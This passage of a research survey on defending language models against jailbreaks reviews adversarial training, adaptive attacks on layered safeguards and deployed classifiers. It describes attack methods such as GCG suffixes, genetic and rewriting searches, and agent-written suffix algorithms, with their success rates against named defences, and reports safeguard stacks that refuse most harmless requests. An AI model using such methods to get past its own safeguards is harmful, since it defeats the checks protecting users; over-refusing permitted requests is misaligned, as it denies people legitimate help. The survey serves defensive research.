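| Paraphrases with shifted embeddings (MixAT) | 12.5% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 74% |
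| MixAT with GCG suffixes added | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56% |

Training on GCG suffixes stopped GCG completely, but 77.5% of requests still got through with at least one other attack. Training on paraphrases left the same share vulnerable, mostly to attacks other than paraphrasing. R2D2's perfect score against GCG is less impressive than it looks, because the model refused about two thirds of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The attack success rates are in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests a test set of only 40 requests, but the gaps between MixAT and the methods that train on a single attack are far too large to be chance.

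The fourth row is continuous adversarial training, which uses no suffixes. It shifts the embeddings of a harmful prompt slightly in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse anyway. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts, so ordinary gradient steps replace the slow search over tokens. The shifted embeddings correspond to no real text, so it is not obvious why resisting them should help against suffixes that someone can type. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers an explanation based on the same kind of linear transformer as the length theorem. It proves an upper limit on the error under suffix attacks, and this limit falls as the permitted shift in the embeddings grows.

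In their experiments, this training took 6 to 16 minutes per model. The win rate in the table is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Win rate on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 85% → 13% | 64% → 8% | 77% → 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% → 7% | 56% → 12% | 91% → 16% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41% → 24% | 24% → 13% | 87% → 68% |
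| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% → 21% | 46% → 15% | 91% → 77% |

The protection extended to attacks not used in training, but the training badly damaged some of the models. Of the four models in the table, Mistral-7B had the lowest GCG success rate after training and also the worst answers. Fu and Wang propose a change to the loss that restored Vicuna's win rate to 65%, with a GCG success rate of 16%, but the same change lowered Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 46% to 30%.

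*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explains why models trained this way can still fail on a simple change of wording, such as rewriting a request in the past tense. Training lowers the worst-case loss around each prompt in a fixed dataset, but a deployed model needs a low worst-case loss over all the prompts people might write. Searching harder for attacks around the same few prompts does not close that gap.

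Their remedy is to sample more prompts. A diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, receives a harmful answer and writes prompts that could have led to it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, kept the 16 most effective for each, and used these 1,600 prompts for continuous adversarial training. The trained models were considerably more robust than models trained with earlier methods.

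Hu and colleagues also prove that the loss on sampled prompts differs from the loss on real ones by at most 2 · C · t, where C is the largest possible loss and t is the average total variation distance between the two distributions. Like SALSA's bound, this is useful only when the distance is small. The theorem also does not directly apply to the data they trained on, because keeping the best 16 of 1,000 prompts changes the distribution. A model of natural language will rarely write gibberish, so a defender would need a suffix generator to cover the suffixes GCG produces.

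### Training on varied generated attacks

If coverage matters most, attackers trained for variety should supply better training data than attackers trained only for success. Lee and colleagues tested this with prompts from their GFlowNet attacker, which samples attacks in proportion to their reward. They fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2b-it, each to refuse 1,024 prompts from a different attack method, then tested every copy against every method's prompts. The copy trained on GFlowNet prompts resisted the other reinforcement learning attackers best, and none of the other copies withstood the GFlowNet prompts. Scores on six general benchmarks barely changed, but those benchmarks do not measure false refusals.

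Kwon and colleagues also tested other attackers when they compared GFlowNet with Stable-GFlowNet. Each column after the first gives success rates on a model copy trained to refuse one method's attacks. Rainbow Teaming fills a grid of preset styles and topics, and Jailbreak-R1 is a larger attacker that other researchers trained against several models.

| Attack | No extra training | Trained on GFlowNet | Trained on Jailbreak-R1 | Trained on Rainbow Teaming | Trained on Stable-GFlowNet |
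|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 4.7% | 19.9% | 64.1% | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 22.5% | 56.3% | 83.2% | 0.8% |

The Rainbow Teaming column shows that tests on familiar attacks can be misleading. A developer who trained a model on Rainbow Teaming attacks and tested it on more of them would measure an attack success rate of 1.8% and might consider the problem solved, but Stable-GFlowNet's attacks would still succeed 83% of the time.

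The comparison has no false refusal rates, so the apparent near-complete coverage in the last column may come partly from refusing too much. The training target for every attack was a standard refusal, and a small model could learn to give it to almost any prompt. Both studies also used whole readable prompts. For suffixes, the obvious experiment is to train one copy of a model on suffixes from a narrow generator and another on suffixes from a broad one, then test both on a third generator.

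### Reacting to a single example

A developer may not have the attacker's generator and may know a new attack only from a few examples caught in use. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether one example is enough. They used six jailbreak strategies, including ciphers, PAIR and long prompts full of examples of a model complying. For each strategy, the defender saw one successful prompt and asked a language model to write up to 1,000 imitations with other harmful goals, a step the researchers call proliferation.

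The best of five defences was a separate classifier, fine-tuned on the imitations and ordinary chats, that checks prompts before they reach the chatbot. Peng and colleagues then tried new attacks of the same kind and altered versions of each strategy. For ciphers, the defender's example used a Caesar cipher or character codes, and the altered version used Morse code. Averaged over three chatbots, the classifier reduced the ASR by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and 93.6% on the altered versions.

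Adding the full number of imitations cut the average ASR over both kinds of test from 12% to about 1.3%. Filters made of text patterns written by a language model also cut the ASR on familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but they lost much more of their effect on altered versions than the classifier did.

Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, because Peng and colleagues set the classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate nearly unchanged. The harmless requests came from a collection of ChatGPT conversations already filtered for inappropriate content, and the classifier had trained on the same collection. The result is therefore little evidence of how often harmless questions on sensitive subjects would be refused.

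None of the six strategies used optimised suffixes, so applying the result to suffix families involves some guesswork. A language model that imitates a gibberish suffix will probably produce strings that don't work as attacks, though they may still help a classifier recognise such strings. The altered versions were also variants of strategies the defender already had examples of. Blocking Morse code with examples of a Caesar cipher is more like blocking gibberish from a new generator than blocking readable suffixes with examples of gibberish alone.

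This approach also lets some attacks succeed before the defender reacts. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise harmful answers after sending them, and note that reacting quickly is not enough if a single answer can cause great harm.

### When resisting one attack means yielding to another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that in some settings no training data would close the gaps in protection. They call two types of perturbation mutually exclusive if every classifier does no better than guessing on average against the two. The gaps described so far could instead come from attacks missing from the training data.

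The example has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η is proportional to 1/√d. A single weak feature reveals almost nothing about the class, but many together reveal a lot. The first attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, which can reverse the means of all the weak features but hardly affects the strong one. The second may make changes whose sizes add up to at most 2, which can reverse the strong feature but has little effect when spread over many weak ones.

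No classifier can resist both attackers. When the first attacker reverses the weak features of an input from class +1, the result has a strong feature typical of class +1 and weak features typical of class −1. When the second attacker reverses the strong feature of an input from class −1, the result has the same kinds of features, with exactly the same probabilities. Whatever label a classifier gives such an input, it is wrong for one of the two classes. The same holds with the classes swapped, so the average error against the two attackers is at least 50%.

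Suffix families do not meet the conditions of this theorem. It needs two attacks that make inputs with different correct labels look the same. A suffix leaves the harmful request in the prompt, and refusing is the right response whichever family the suffix comes from. A model that refuses everything resists all families at once, so no two of them can be mutually exclusive in this sense. (A readable suffix that changes the meaning of a request is an exception, since the right response may change with it.)

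The limit on false refusals could still create a milder conflict if each added family makes the model refuse a few more harmless requests. The evidence is mixed. When *MixAT* added GCG suffixes to the training of Zephyr-7B, the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that the model answered fell from 74% to 56%. On Llama-3-8B, the same addition raised the share from 40% to 48%.

### The average attack or the worst one

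A defender who trains on several families has to decide how to combine them. If sₖ is a suffix from family k for the request x, the two obvious choices for the training loss are

average: (1/n) · Σₖ L(θ, x + sₖ)

worst: maxₖ L(θ, x + sₖ)

The average across families can look good while one family remains unblocked, and an attacker who finds that family will use only that one. Training on the worst attack for each request matches this attacker's behaviour. With generators that need little compute, this training is easy to approximate by sampling a few suffixes from each family and training on the one with the highest loss.

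Tramèr and Boneh compared both choices on images. The table gives the share of 1,000 test images that a classifier still labelled correctly when the attacker could pick the more damaging of two attacks for each image. In the last column, the attacker could combine a weaker version of each attack.

| Images and attacks | Trained on the average | Trained on the worst | Trained on the worst, combined attacks |
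|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits: small changes to all pixels, or rotation and shifting | 82.9% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| Small photographs: small changes to all pixels, or rotation and shifting | 65.2% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| Small photographs: small changes to all pixels, or larger changes to a few | 59.4% | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Training on the worst attack did slightly better each time, but chance could explain differences this small. Both choices did worse than separate classifiers did against one attack each. For the digits, two of these classifiers reached at least 91.4% on their own attacks.

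Both also require an attack of every type for every training example, so the computation grows with the number of types. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) avoids this by using only some of the types at each step, assuming that training only has to cover them all over time. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) keeps several types but adapts their weights during training. For suffixes, reducing the computation matters most when one of the families still needs a full search.

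Training on the worst attack works only as well as the search used to find that attack. On handwritten digits, a classifier trained against three types of pixel change seemed to resist all of them, but attacks that did not use gradients cut its accuracy to about 50%. Training had flattened the gradients that the training attacks followed. The same could happen to a language model trained on GCG suffixes, so its developer should include a search without gradients among the held-out methods.

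Classifiers that had trained on rotations and on pixel changes separately lost 10 to 21 percentage points of accuracy when an attacker combined the two at reduced strength. A model that has trained on gibberish suffixes and on paraphrased requests may likewise be weaker against a prompt that contains both.

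## Testing layered defences against an attacker who adapts

Even a model trained on several suffix families fails to refuse some attacks, so developers usually add more safeguards. One filter may check the prompt, another may check the answer, and the model can refuse in between. An attack must get past every layer. To measure how much protection the layers give, a tester has to search for new prompts with the defence in place, as an adaptive attacker would.

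### Why a fixed set of suffixes overstates safety

Suppose a tester has a stored set S₀ of suffixes, while an attacker can search a larger set S that contains it. Let b(x, s) be 1 if suffix s breaks request x on the defended system, and 0 otherwise. The best possible result for each request is then

fixed test: max over s in S₀ of b(x, s)

adaptive attack: max over s in S of b(x, s)

An adaptive attacker can also use the stored suffixes, so the best adaptive attack has an ASR at least as high as the fixed test's. The fixed test's ASR is often much lower, because the searches that produced the stored suffixes ran against models without the defence and so didn't favour suffixes that would survive it. The gap grows if developers also tune the defence on the stored suffixes.

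A real search covers only part of S, so an adaptive test can also miss working suffixes. A successful search proves that an attacker can break the defence, but a failed one may only mean that the search was too weak.

### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. They used gradient search, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search guided by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work and let it adjust to the defence's responses.

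| Type of defence | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Extra text in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | every case tested |
| Training on known attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
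| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check based on a secret | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
| Check based on a secret | Data Sentinel | every case tested |

A benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a reported 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign.

AmpleGCG-Plus broke circuit breakers on only ten of 520 requests. An attack that used reinforcement learning against the defended model wrote readable prompts and succeeded on every request in a different test set. A defence can therefore stop nearly all of one suffix family and still give little protection against an attacker who is free to use another kind of prompt. The result does not show that a fresh suffix search would do as well as the readable prompts.

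Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient searches for text unreliable, although theirs succeeded 96% of the time against RPO. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every case. This compares one algorithm with the combined efforts of a large group.

Some of these conditions favour the attacker. The searches against detectors used the detector's confidence score, which a commercial service does not have to reveal. Nasr and colleagues also allowed a lot of computation, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail rather than how much computation an attack would need. They tested ten of the 12 defences against prompt injection and only RPO and circuit breakers against jailbreaks.

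AI agents can now help design attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new suffix-search algorithms, the best of which beat an open safety classifier on 80% of test queries. Existing methods beat it on less than 50%.

### When two layers fail together

Nasr and colleagues also got past several detectors used together and concluded that adding more filters does not fix the underlying weakness. A second layer helps less the more often it misses the same prompts as the first.

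Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that a prompt gets past each of two layers. The probability that it gets past both is

joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Record each layer's result as 1 if the prompt passes and 0 if it doesn't. The average of the product of the two results equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. The covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, and a result that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

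Suppose the first layer fails on 20% of prompts (p₁ = 0.2) and the second on 30% (p₂ = 0.3). Both fail on 6% of prompts if their failures are independent, and on 15% if the failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.5. With that correlation, the second layer stops only about a quarter of the prompts that pass the first, compared with 70% under independence. The attacker's chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts rises from 46% to about 80%.

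Even when the two layers' failures are correlated, the second layer helps whenever it blocks something the first lets through. The joint failure rate can never exceed the smaller of the two separate rates, which is 20% here.

### Seven safeguards and three questions

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that people often recommend layering on the assumption that different defences make different mistakes, without measuring whether they do. They separate three questions:

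- Do separate attacks on two safeguards break the same harmful requests, even if they use different prompts?
- Does the same prompt get past both safeguards?
- How often does an attacker beat the whole stack?

The formula for joint failure applies only when the same prompt faces both safeguards, not to separate attacks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and repeated the study with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refuses more readily:

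- a perplexity filter that checks short windows of text
- a check for unusual tokens
- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer
- a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe
- a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse
- a vote over randomly edited copies of the prompt, as in SmoothLLM

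They set the thresholds of the perplexity filter, the token check and the probes to block 1% of a collection of 805 ordinary instructions.

Their main attack was a genetic search, which recombines readable sentences around the request and keeps the combinations that work best. They ran a separate search against each safeguard, adapted to how that safeguard worked, and repeated the attack three times on 100 harmful requests. They also tried a language model that reads the target's answers and rewrites its own prompts. This second attack evaluated a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search.

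| Safeguard on Vicuna-7B | ASR, genetic search | ASR, rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Perplexity filter | 72% | 24% |
| Unusual-token check | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Vote over edited copies | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The guard model provided almost all the protection against the genetic search. Of the other six safeguards, the vote helped a little and the rest made no measurable difference. But the rewriting attack got past the guard 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the search effort. Alotaibi and Ahmed think it succeeded because the guard classified its reworded requests as harmless, but flagged the genetic search's combinations as jailbreaks.

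About 81% of rewriting attempts failed against the guard, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all, so the guard added little protection. The refusal prompt, which had done nothing against the genetic search, cut the rewriting attack's success rate by two thirds. A developer who tested with only one of these attacks would have chosen a safeguard that did little against the other.

### The repeat-run control

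One can test whether two safeguards leave the same requests vulnerable by attacking each separately and correlating the lists of requests on which the attacks succeed. For the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like strong evidence of shared blind spots when there is no control for comparison.

Alotaibi and Ahmed provided the control by running the genetic search repeatedly against Vicuna-7B with no safeguards. The results of pairs of runs had an average correlation of 0.62. At that level, about 15 of every 100 requests would succeed in only one of the two runs.

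No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above the control's 0.62. Five pairs exceeded it by at most 0.03, but the control varied between 0.56 and 0.66. Pairs that included the guard model had much lower correlations, from 0.01 to 0.11, because the guard blocked so many attacks that few successes remained to correlate.

Much of the correlation arises because some requests are easier to break than others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for each request's success rate without safeguards, the average correlation for the 15 pairs fell from 0.59 to 0.17.

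This does not mean that the safeguards fail independently, because an attacker benefits from easy requests whether or not two filters share a flaw. The comparison was also too imprecise to detect a modest shared flaw, since the typical 95% confidence interval for a pair was 0.34 wide. The control was even less useful on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests without safeguards and the correlations between runs were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17.

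The labels were uncertain because the automated judge sometimes changed its verdict on the same answer, so one of the researchers read 618 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. With these human labels, the control fell only from 0.62 to 0.59, and no pair without the guard was above it.

### One prompt against every safeguard

Alotaibi and Ahmed next collected the 800 final prompts from the searches against each safeguard and against the bare model, and sent every prompt through every safeguard. The perplexity filter and the early-layer probe blocked none. The token check blocked 7, the middle-layer probe 30, and the guard model 786.

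The perplexity filter and the early-layer probe both passed every prompt to the model unchanged, so their results were identical to each other and to those of the undefended model. The resulting correlation of exactly 1 between the two defences would usually suggest that they had the same blind spot. A test of joint failure should therefore include a run with no defence, to check whether the defences had any effect.

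The safeguards' weakness also helps explain the result with separate attacks. If two safeguards block almost nothing, attacking each of them is nearly the same as attacking the bare model twice, so their correlation should be close to the control. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether well-functioning layers of different kinds would fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that the measurement works best when defences are weak.

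A high block rate can also mislead. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but almost all of those would have failed anyway. The token check blocked only 295, including many that would otherwise have succeeded.

### Attacking the whole stack

The last test ran the genetic search against several safeguards working together. The predicted figures below are the shares of requests for which the search had got past every one of those safeguards when each was tested separately.

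| Safeguards on Vicuna-7B | Predicted ASR | Measured ASR | ASR against the strongest one alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| All except the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Perplexity filter and token check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token check and vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

Adding a second safeguard gave no measurable benefit in any of the four pairs. Without the guard, six safeguards together did somewhat better than the strongest of them alone. Adding those six to the guard reduced the attack success rate by less than a percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

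The attack succeeded clearly more often than predicted except against the full stack, where the difference was also within chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between the safeguards, such as one changing the text that another receives, but the randomness of the search may explain much of it. If two runs each break 74% of requests and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.62, the formula for joint failure predicts that only 67% of requests break in both. A prediction based on two separate runs would therefore be about seven points too low even if neither safeguard had any effect. The gaps for the four pairs are close to that size.

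Testing safeguards separately is a poor substitute for attacking the complete system. The measured 2.3% applies only to the genetic search. The rewriting attack did much better against the guard, so a low ASR for one attack on a stack does not show that the stack is safe from others.

In 300 attempts on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the search never got past all seven safeguards. Without the guard, it succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with 5.3% against the refusal prompt alone.

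On this model, the search against the vote over edited copies succeeded on 50% of requests, while the search against the undefended model succeeded on only 15%. Most of the difference arose because the search against the vote had to find prompts that still worked after random edits, and those prompts succeeded on 42% of requests even with the vote removed. An adaptive search against a defence can therefore find attacks that are also stronger against the undefended model.

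### The cost in false refusals

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false refusals on 100 harmless prompts designed as counterparts to the harmful requests, and on 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models often refuse. They counted both model refusals and safeguard blocks as refusals, because the user gets no answer in either case.

| Safeguards on Vicuna-7B | Harmless counterparts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
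|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal prompt | 39% | 86% |
| Seven safeguards, predicted from separate tests | 60% | 90% |
| Seven safeguards together | 83% | 99.5% |

Using all seven safeguards instead of the guard alone reduced the genetic search's success rate from 3.0% to 2.3%, but more than tripled refusals of the harmless counterparts. The full stack comes close to the defence that refuses everything, so its low attack success rate is poor evidence that layering can block attacks without refusing too many harmless requests.

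The prediction of 60% assumes that the stack refuses a harmless prompt only if at least one safeguard refuses it on its own. The stack refused 23 more harmless prompts than predicted. Two of the safeguards change how the model answers, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. Unlike the ASR predictions, this comparison is not affected by the randomness of a search, because the harmless prompts stayed the same.

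Thresholds set on ordinary requests were also a poor guide to how the safeguards would treat sensitive ones. The middle-layer probe was meant to block 1% of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless counterparts. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the seven-safeguard stack refused all 500 harmless prompts, though the model alone refused 50% of the counterparts and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts.

### Results for a gradient suffix

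The ASRs so far are for readable prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried a universal suffix, prepared in advance by a gradient search and added unchanged to all 100 requests. It succeeded 32% of the time on undefended Vicuna-7B.

The perplexity filter blocked every prompt with the suffix, and the guard model also cut the ASR to zero. The vote reduced it to 5% and the refusal prompt to 13%. The token check and the two probes left it between 29% and 32%.

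The perplexity filter looked perfect against this suffix but had no measurable effect on the genetic search. If the tester had used only the stored suffix, the filter would have seemed as good as the guard model while using much less compute. The test also covered only one member of a suffix family.

### Which combinations work best against fixed attacks

Luo and Han (2026) tested a wider range of combinations in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, with 19 attacks and 15 defences. They first compared the attacks on six models without added defences. Each type of attack had a fixed number of attempts per request, and a control repeated the plain request the same number of times.

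With 15 attempts, GCG's suffixes succeeded on an average of 50% of requests across the six models and AmpleGCG's on 44%, while repeating the plain request succeeded on 30%. On GPT-4o, the figures were 15%, 16% and 7%. On Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant model, they were 2%, 5% and 5%, so neither set of suffixes did better than repetition.

Luo and Han tested the defences against five of the strongest attacks, two using optimised suffixes and three using readable text. They measured how much each defence reduced the attack success rate on Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, averaged over the five attacks.

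Their results give a rough check on whether different guard models make the same mistakes. WildGuard reduced attack success to 20% of its original level when it checked prompts, and the small classifier Prompt Guard 2 reduced it to 46%. If their failures were independent, using both should reduce it to about 9%. The table compares such predictions with the measured results.

| Guard models | Success left if independent | Success left, measured |
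|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-safeguard, checking prompts | 14% | 18% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard, checking prompts | 9% | 13% |
| All three of these, checking prompts | 3% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, checking answers | 10% | 16% |

In every case, more attacks got through than would have if the guards failed independently. The comparison is approximate because it averages over different attacks and over several attempts per request. Still, the combinations did much better than their members alone, so these guards were more complementary than most of the safeguards Alotaibi and Ahmed paired.

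For systems where security matters most, Luo and Han recommend combining a reminder to behave responsibly with two guards on the prompt and three on the answer. The combination reduced attack success by an average of 97.4%, but it added about two seconds to each answer and lowered scores for the quality of ordinary answers by 9.2%. A lighter combination of Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard reduced attack success by 86.7% with no noticeable delay.

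They then tried the recommendations on two newer small models with 200 harmful requests, most of them new. They measured false refusal rates on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Without the added defences, the models refused none of these harmless prompts.

| Model and defence | Reduction in attack success | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, six-part defence | 100% | 7.6% |
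| GPT-5.4-mini, two guards on the prompt | 90.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, six-part defence | 96.3% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two guards on the prompt | 84.8% | 1.2% |

These results are much more encouraging than those for the seven-safeguard stack, with far fewer false refusals. But Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success on undefended models and did not tailor them to the defences. They acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. Since Nasr and colleagues beat PromptGuard more than 90% of the time once they adapted their attack to it, the reductions in the table should be read as protection against known attacks.

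Luo and Han left out the most advanced commercial models partly because the attacks almost never worked on them in early trials. Another difficulty was that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations, which makes results hard to reproduce. Such filters could also make repeated attempts much less useful to an attacker, a benefit that tests of a fixed defence don't capture.

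### Safeguards on deployed models

Anthropic uses classifiers to protect its public Claude Fable models. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent queries on some sensitive topics to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Because a false alarm gives the user a weaker answer instead of no answer, cautious filtering is less disruptive for users.

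Anthropic changed these safeguards several times within months. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported in July that in over 99% of cases, a new classifier blocked a known jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. The figure covers only that technique.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. The company continued to block work with both harmless and dangerous uses in fields such as virology and toxicology. After a change this large, results from earlier jailbreak tests may no longer apply to the system people use.

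Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the opposite choice for cybersecurity. Because the new model was more capable, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless uses. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. How reassuring this is depends on how hard the testers searched and whether they could adapt their attacks to the classifiers.

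Anthropic also limits who can use a model with fewer safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. This reduces the conflict between security and false refusals, because a researcher whose legitimate work triggers Fable's filters has another way to get an answer.

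In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models while it improves its safeguards against misuse. The company wants its safety and security measures to keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (AppleInsider, 2026) links the decision to better testing and to making the models harder for bad actors to misuse.

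Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the release pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues in the opening pages that the risk of misuse depends on both a developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. The delay is mainly meant to give the company time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The release pause bears more directly on jailbreaks because it keeps new models away from the public while Anthropic works on the filters.
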